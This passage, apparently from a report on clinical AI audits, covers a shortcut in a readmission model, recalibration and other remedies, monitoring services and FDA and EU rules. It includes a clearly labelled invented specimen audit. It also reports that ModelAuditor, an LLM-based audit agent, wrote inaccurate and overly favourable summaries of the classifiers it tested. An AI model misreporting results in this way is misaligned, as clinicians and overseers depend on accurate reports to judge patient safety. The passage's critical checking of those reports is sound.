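The calculation requires independent edits. If the auditor makes ten edits to each of 30 patients' records, and a patient's ten results always agree, the test has only 30 independent results and the limit rises to 9.5%. Mussabayeva and colleagues had a similar problem with 15,312 segments of brain recordings that came from only four people. If they had treated the segments as independent, their confidence intervals would have been 14 to 31 times too narrow, and they would have reported differences between 27 of 28 pairs of models instead of 9.

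The limit also applies only to inputs like those tested. If all 300 patients were adults who came through the emergency department, the result gives no information about children or planned admissions. It also gives no information about other edits, such as changing the day and the ward together.

The auditor also has to define what counts as a change. If only a change in the alert counts, a model could add one percentage point to every weekend patient's risk and still pass, as long as none of the 300 was close to the alert threshold. The report should also give the confidence interval with the verdict, so readers can see how large an effect the data still allow. Under PhysioTRACE's rules, for example, an audit with too few patients returns "no reliance" because its interval includes zero.

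### A specimen statement

The following statement is invented, except for the accuracies of 88% and 62%, which are illustrative figures from an example by Vlontzos and colleagues.

| Item | Invented statement for the readmission model |
|---|---|
| Model and access | Version 4.2, with its parameters unchanged. The auditor could send records and receive predicted risks, but could not see inside the model. The partner hospital ran it on its own computers, so the vendor could not alter the answers. |
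| Auditor | A statistician whom the partner hospital employs. The vendor read the report before publication but had no right to change it. |
| Feature and grounds | Day of admission, weekend or weekday. Two doctors and the home hospital's head of admissions judged it spurious because of the written triage policy. They also reviewed 1,600 charts from the home hospital. Among equally ill patients, readmission was 1 percentage point higher after weekend admissions (95% interval: −3 to 5). |
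| Environments | The home and partner hospitals, adults discharged from January to September 2026. |
| Assumed to be the same | Both hospitals count unplanned returns within 30 days. The auditor compared their written definitions but not individual records. The auditor also assumed that the day itself does not affect readmission at the partner, where nobody reviewed charts. |
| Altered inputs | The auditor drew 600 of the partner's weekend patients at random and changed the day to Tuesday, with one edit per patient. The auditor left out 20 patients because neither hospital had a Tuesday patient of similar age with the same diagnosis. |
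| Controls | Changing Tuesday to Wednesday in 580 other records moved the predicted risk by 0.1 points on average. |
| Smallest detectable effect | The auditor planted a weekend effect of 1 point in the outputs of a stand-in model that ignores the day. The test found it in 38 of 40 runs. |
| Thresholds | The auditor recorded these on 2 November 2026, before the first query. An average change of at least 2 points counts as reliance. A loss of at least 2 points of accuracy at the partner counts as harm. |
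| Result | Changing the day to Tuesday lowered the predicted risk by 9 points on average (95% interval: 8.5 to 9.5). When the auditor did this for every weekend admission among 5,000 partner patients, accuracy rose from 62% to 70% (95% interval for the gain: 7 to 9 points). The model relies on the day, and this does harm at the partner. The remaining 18 points of the gap to the home hospital's 88% are unexplained. |
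| Not covered | Children, maternity patients, other features and other hospitals. |
| Repeat the audit | If the vendor releases a new version, if either hospital changes its weekend triage or its definition of readmission, or if the partner starts using the model for patients outside the tested group. In any case by November 2027. |

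## Acting on a finding when the model stays in use

The invented audit found that the readmission model relies on the day of admission, which lowers its accuracy at the partner hospital by about 8 points. The partner now has seven main options. The table lists them in order, from those that leave the model alone to those that replace it.

| Option | Access needed | Effect on the reliance | What to test again |
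|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the model | Authority to switch it off | The reliance no longer matters, because nobody uses the predictions | Whatever takes the model's place, including staff judgement |
| Restrict it to certain sites or patients | Control over where it runs | None, but the model no longer scores the patients it would harm | Performance among the remaining patients |
| Standardise or block an input | Control over what the model receives | Removes the effect of that input, but not of others that carry the same information | Accuracy, calibration and reliance on related inputs |
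| Change the alert threshold or recalibrate | Predictions and local outcomes | Offsets some of the errors, while the reliance remains | Alerts, missed cases and calibration in each group |
| Remove a direction from the representation | Embeddings, and a way to insert a step before the head | Reduces it if most of the information lies in that direction | The reversal test and ordinary performance |
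| Refit the last layer | Embeddings and labelled records | Can reduce it, depending on the records | Reliance, calibration and thresholds |
| Retrain fully | Training data, outcomes and computing power | Unknown until someone audits the new model | Everything |

Someone also needs the authority to act. In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), Marcus Schabacker, head of the US healthcare safety nonprofit ECRI, advises hospitals to decide before introducing a tool who can take it offline. Otherwise, the model can keep running for months after an audit finds a fault, while committees discuss whose decision it is.

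### What recalibration leaves in place

Recalibration is often the easiest fix because it requires only predictions and outcomes. It can correct the average predicted risk at the partner site while the model still uses the shortcut to rank patients.

Take the same two hospitals as before, with severe cases making up 60% of the home hospital's weekend admissions and 20% of all others. Half of severe patients return, and a tenth of the rest. The records leave out severity but include a blood test, which is abnormal in half of severe patients and a quarter of the rest. A model that learned the correct risks at home from the test and the day would do the following with 1,400 patients at the partner:

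| Patients at the partner | Number | Actual risk | Model's prediction | After recalibration | After recalibrating weekends separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekend, abnormal test | 120 | 23% | 40% | 34% | 23% |
| Weekend, normal test | 280 | 16% | 30% | 25% | 16% |
| Weekday, abnormal test | 300 | 23% | 23% | 19% | 23% |
| Weekday, normal test | 700 | 16% | 16% | 12% | 16% |
| All | 1,400 | 18% | 22% | 18% | 18% |

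The ordinary recalibration multiplies every patient's odds of readmission by 0.76, which brings the average predicted risk down to the correct 18%. But every weekend patient still ranks above every weekday patient. If the hospital has the staff to telephone 400 patients after discharge and follows the ranking, it will call all the weekend patients, of whom 72 will return. Calling 400 patients with abnormal tests would reach about 93 who will return.

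Recalibration has also made the weekday predictions worse, since they were already right. Suppose the hospital acts on any risk above 20%. After recalibration, it no longer acts on the 300 weekday patients with abnormal tests, but it still acts on the 280 weekend patients with normal tests, whose risk is lower. Moving the threshold instead would not fix this, because it only changes how far down the same ranking the hospital acts.

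Recalibrating weekends separately works much better here, as the last column shows. This requires knowing what the shortcut is, which the audit revealed. The model still relies on the day, but the correction cancels the effect. If the partner later adopts the home hospital's weekend triage, the correction will itself cause errors.

The partner could also give the model "Tuesday" as the admission day for every patient. In this example, the predictions would then be exactly right, because the partner's patients resemble the home hospital's weekday patients all week. At a hospital where 60% of admissions are severe every day, the right constant would be "Saturday". The partner doesn't need outcomes to make this change, only to test it. Or it could use the model only for weekday admissions, which would leave two sevenths of its patients without a prediction.

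Blocking an input is much harder with images. A hospital can cover the metal token on an X-ray, but Zech and colleagues found that most regions of an image were enough to identify the hospital, so plenty of other clues would remain.

### Changing the last steps of the model

Removing a direction from the representation can work, but it can also destroy useful information. In the PhysioTRACE audits, this remedy passed for one ECG encoder and failed for the other.

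Refitting the last layer changes how the model uses the embeddings but keeps the embeddings fixed. The new head should ignore the device, like the one with weights (0.8, −0.6) in the earlier example. To fit it, the hospital needs labelled records that include every combination of device and diagnosis. Device and diagnosis must also be unrelated in those records, either as collected or after reweighting.

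Mussabayeva and colleagues fitted their control heads to reweighted records, as the hospital would, so their results suggest what refitting can achieve. For CLEF-Small, the encoder whose remedy failed, the control head had an AUROC of 0.856 when device and diagnosis were unrelated, against 0.828 after removing the direction. When the association reversed, removing the direction gave the higher AUROC, 0.847 against 0.831. A hospital might therefore prefer to refit the head if it expects the association to disappear, and to remove the direction if it expects a reversal.

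A refitted head can learn new shortcuts from the records used to fit it. If the partner fits it only on its own patients' records, the head may learn the partner's peculiarities in place of the home hospital's. The scores will also have a different scale, so an alert threshold chosen for the old head no longer means the same thing.

### ModelAuditor and full retraining

ModelAuditor is an automated audit whose advice leads to full retraining. Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI*, built it on the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The user supplies a trained image classifier and some labelled images, and describes where the classifier will run. Two copies of the language model debate which performance measures to use and which of 22 alterations, such as blur or a change in brightness, resemble the conditions the classifier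 will face. ModelAuditor applies the alterations to a sample of the images, measures how much performance falls and writes a report with recommendations. An audit takes under ten minutes on a laptop and costs less than $0.50.

The recommendations are mostly augmentations, which are random changes to the training images. If the colours of tissue slides vary at random during training, colour becomes a poor clue to which hospital a slide came from, so using it helps the network less.

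Kuhn and Buettner trained four types of network on each of three tasks and tested them on images from other sources. They compared ModelAuditor's recommendations with no augmentation and with AutoAugment, a standard set of alterations not tailored to the task. The table shows averages over the four networks. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The "original source" column is for training without augmentation.

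| Task and new source | Measure | Original source | New source, no augmentation | New source, AutoAugment | New source, ModelAuditor's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer in tissue slides, another hospital | Balanced accuracy | 98.8% | 86.1% | 92.0% | 93.7% |
| Findings in chest X-rays, other hospitals and equipment | AUROC | 0.781 | 0.742 | 0.773 | 0.776 |
| Skin lesions, from Vienna to an Australian clinic | AUROC | Not reported | 0.785 | 0.730 | 0.809 |

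According to the paper's summary, the recommendations recovered 15–25% of the lost performance. The detailed results for tissue slides are better, with retraining closing 29–70% of the gap in balanced accuracy, depending on the network. But AutoAugment closed 28–52% without any audit, so much of the benefit came from augmentation in general. For X-rays, the two methods performed almost equally well, and both also raised the scores on images from the original source. The recommendations made the clearest difference for skin lesions, where AutoAugment made performance worse. Kuhn and Buettner describe that test as a demographic shift, but the two clinics also differed in their cameras and lighting.

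These results measure performance and don't show whether the retrained networks dropped a particular shortcut. ModelAuditor's alterations test whether a classifier still performs well on a darker or blurrier picture, but not whether it uses a hospital tag.

ModelAuditor's written reports also need checking. In an audit of a melanoma classifier, changes in brightness lowered sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.47. ModelAuditor reported that the classifier would miss every third melanoma, but a sensitivity of 0.47 means it misses more than half. After one network was retrained on tissue slides, a fresh copy of ModelAuditor reported that the network could perform consistently with different scanning equipment. But the network's balanced accuracy was 98% on slides from the original source and 88% on slides from the new hospital.

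### Monitoring after the decision

Whichever option the hospital chooses, the assumptions behind it can stop holding later. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that most hospitals would be late to notice, because they check models by hand, irregularly and in response to complaints. It cites an earlier review that found only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

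Their proposal is to treat monitoring as a series of statistical tests with known error rates. One kind of test asks whether the data have changed, and another whether performance has fallen by more than the hospital can tolerate:

$$H_0: M_{0} - M_{1} \le \tau \qquad\text{against}\qquad H_1: M_{0} - M_{1} > \tau$$

M₀ and M₁ are the model's performance before and after deployment, and τ is the largest acceptable loss. Known error rates matter because a hospital will test repeatedly. A weekly test with a 5% chance of a false alarm has a 93% chance of producing at least one in a year, if the weeks are independent. Staff who have investigated several false alarms may well ignore a real one. The second test also needs outcomes. Dolin and colleagues treat the shortage of outcomes as an open problem.

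FAMOS, a monitoring service tested at two large hospital trusts in Britain's National Health Service, mostly avoids the need for outcomes. It also avoids pooling patients' data. Each trust processes its X-rays on its own network, and only summary figures go to a central dashboard. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, simulated its use with two commercial X-ray tools and past images, 898 from one trust and 564 from the other. FAMOS tracked three things:

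- Inputs. It flagged 78 of the 898 images at the first trust as unusual, and most of these had real problems such as poor positioning. The method sets its threshold so that it flags a little under a tenth of the images in any case, so the number itself isn't a sign of drift.
- Outputs. It checked whether each tool reported a finding much more or less often than expected for patients of that age and sex. Four findings triggered an alarm. Luis and colleagues ran many such checks without correcting for their number, so some of these may be chance.
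- Agreement. Radiology staff accepted or rejected the tools' results in ten sessions over three months. At one trust, agreement was stable. At the other, it rose from about 71% to 83% according to the fitted model. The staff may have learned when to trust the tools, or they may have stopped checking, and without correct diagnoses nobody can say which.

The study shows that two institutions can run such a system and share results without sharing patients' records. It doesn't show that the system catches harmful failures, because Luis and colleagues didn't measure the tools' accuracy or test any remedies. Some of the researchers also work for the company that makes the platform. FAMOS would probably miss the partner hospital's problem, because the readmission model's inputs and outputs barely change if weekend patients stop being sicker while the records look much the same.

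In the study, the platform's retention policy deleted raw monitoring data after 30 days, before anyone had extracted the second trust's data, so the input and output results cover only the first trust. The same policy would delete a readmission model's monitoring data just as the outcomes arrived.

### What regulators require

The most relevant US document is the FDA's guidance on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their life, which was published in January 2025 and is still a draft. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* quotes its advice that manufacturers should generally have a plan for monitoring performance after release. According to FDA Law Blog's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* (2025), the FDA also asks for separate results by patient group, the site that supplied the data, equipment and other confounding factors that may affect performance.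 Such results could reveal harm caused by a shortcut, but a manufacturer could supply them all without testing what the model relies on.

The draft is not for implementation, according to the official notice in the Federal Register (2025). In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing it is among the FDA's top priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027.

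In autumn 2025, the FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asked how people measure AI devices in real use, what triggers a closer look and how they respond when performance falls. It asked about performance and drift, not what a model relies on, and it created no duties. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on generative AI devices that also covers monitoring. The paper asks for feedback and sets no rules.

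The rules on changing a model are more developed. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (finalized in December 2024, reissued in August 2025) lets a manufacturer include a plan for future changes when it applies to sell a device. The plan should describe the changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their possible effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. A vendor whose accepted plan covers local recalibration or a refitted last layer could therefore respond to an audit much faster than one without such a plan. The plan has to cover validation of each change, but the FDA's summary of the guidance lists no requirement to examine what the model relies on.

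Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data for as long as a system is in use, but it doesn't mention finding out which features a model uses. High-risk systems include AI in medical devices that need an outside body's assessment. This monitoring duty does not yet apply to those devices as of December 2026. The Act, adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2027 as their starting date, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year. The EU's separate rules on medical devices already require manufacturers to monitor their products after sale.

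### The dispute over new duties

Device makers told the FDA that it needs no new system for AI, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. The trade group AdvaMed wants the agency to rely on the quality management rules that already cover all devices. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association points out that those rules require companies to monitor feedback, handle complaints and deal with faulty products. The manufacturer Olympus adds that companies already study device logs and complaints. A second system would repeat much of this work, and hospitals would presumably pay some of the cost through higher prices.

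The weakness of this argument is that someone has to notice a fault before they can complain about it. In the example above, the model gives a weekend patient with an abnormal test a 40% risk of returning when the real figure is 23%. At either rate most such patients don't return, so no single case looks like an error. The fault appears only when someone compares predictions with outcomes for many patients, as independent evaluators did with Epic's sepsis model. Existing quality rules could accommodate that comparison, but handling complaints won't by itself lead anyone to make it.

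The American Hospital Association asked for a narrower change, to the form manufacturers already use to report harm to the FDA. The form has categories only for malfunction, injury and death, and the association wants it to cover problems specific to AI, such as bias and drift. Schabacker goes further and advises hospitals to ask suppliers whose data they used, to compare themselves with hospitals that already use the device, and to test it locally where the evidence doesn't fit their patients. No FDA rule described here obliges hospitals to follow this advice.

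A hospital testing a model locally needs some 900 patients with known outcomes to measure an accuracy of about 70% to within 3 points, whether it discharges 2,000 patients a year or 50,000. ModelAuditor's $0.50 cost doesn't include labelling images, retraining a classifier or the time of people who can judge the report. Luis and colleagues note that many hospitals lack the staff and systems for monitoring, and they leave its cost to future studies.

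ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December that the FDA had awarded it a contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) describes a plan to analyse 12 months of data from participating hospitals and publish the results on public dashboards. ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, so the results won't be available soon. A hospital could eventually learn from them that a device performs worse at similar hospitals, but it would still need an audit to find out why.

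The vendor and the partner also hold different data. The vendor has the training data and the parameters, so it can retrain the model, but it can't see how the model fails at the partner. The partner has the records and outcomes that show the failure but usually can't change the model. An arrangement like FAMOS could help show what a model relies on, as well as help with its performance. Each hospital could swap the day of admission in its own records, run the model locally and report only the average change in the predictions. The vendor would have to permit those queries, and a hospital is in the best position to ask before it signs the contract.
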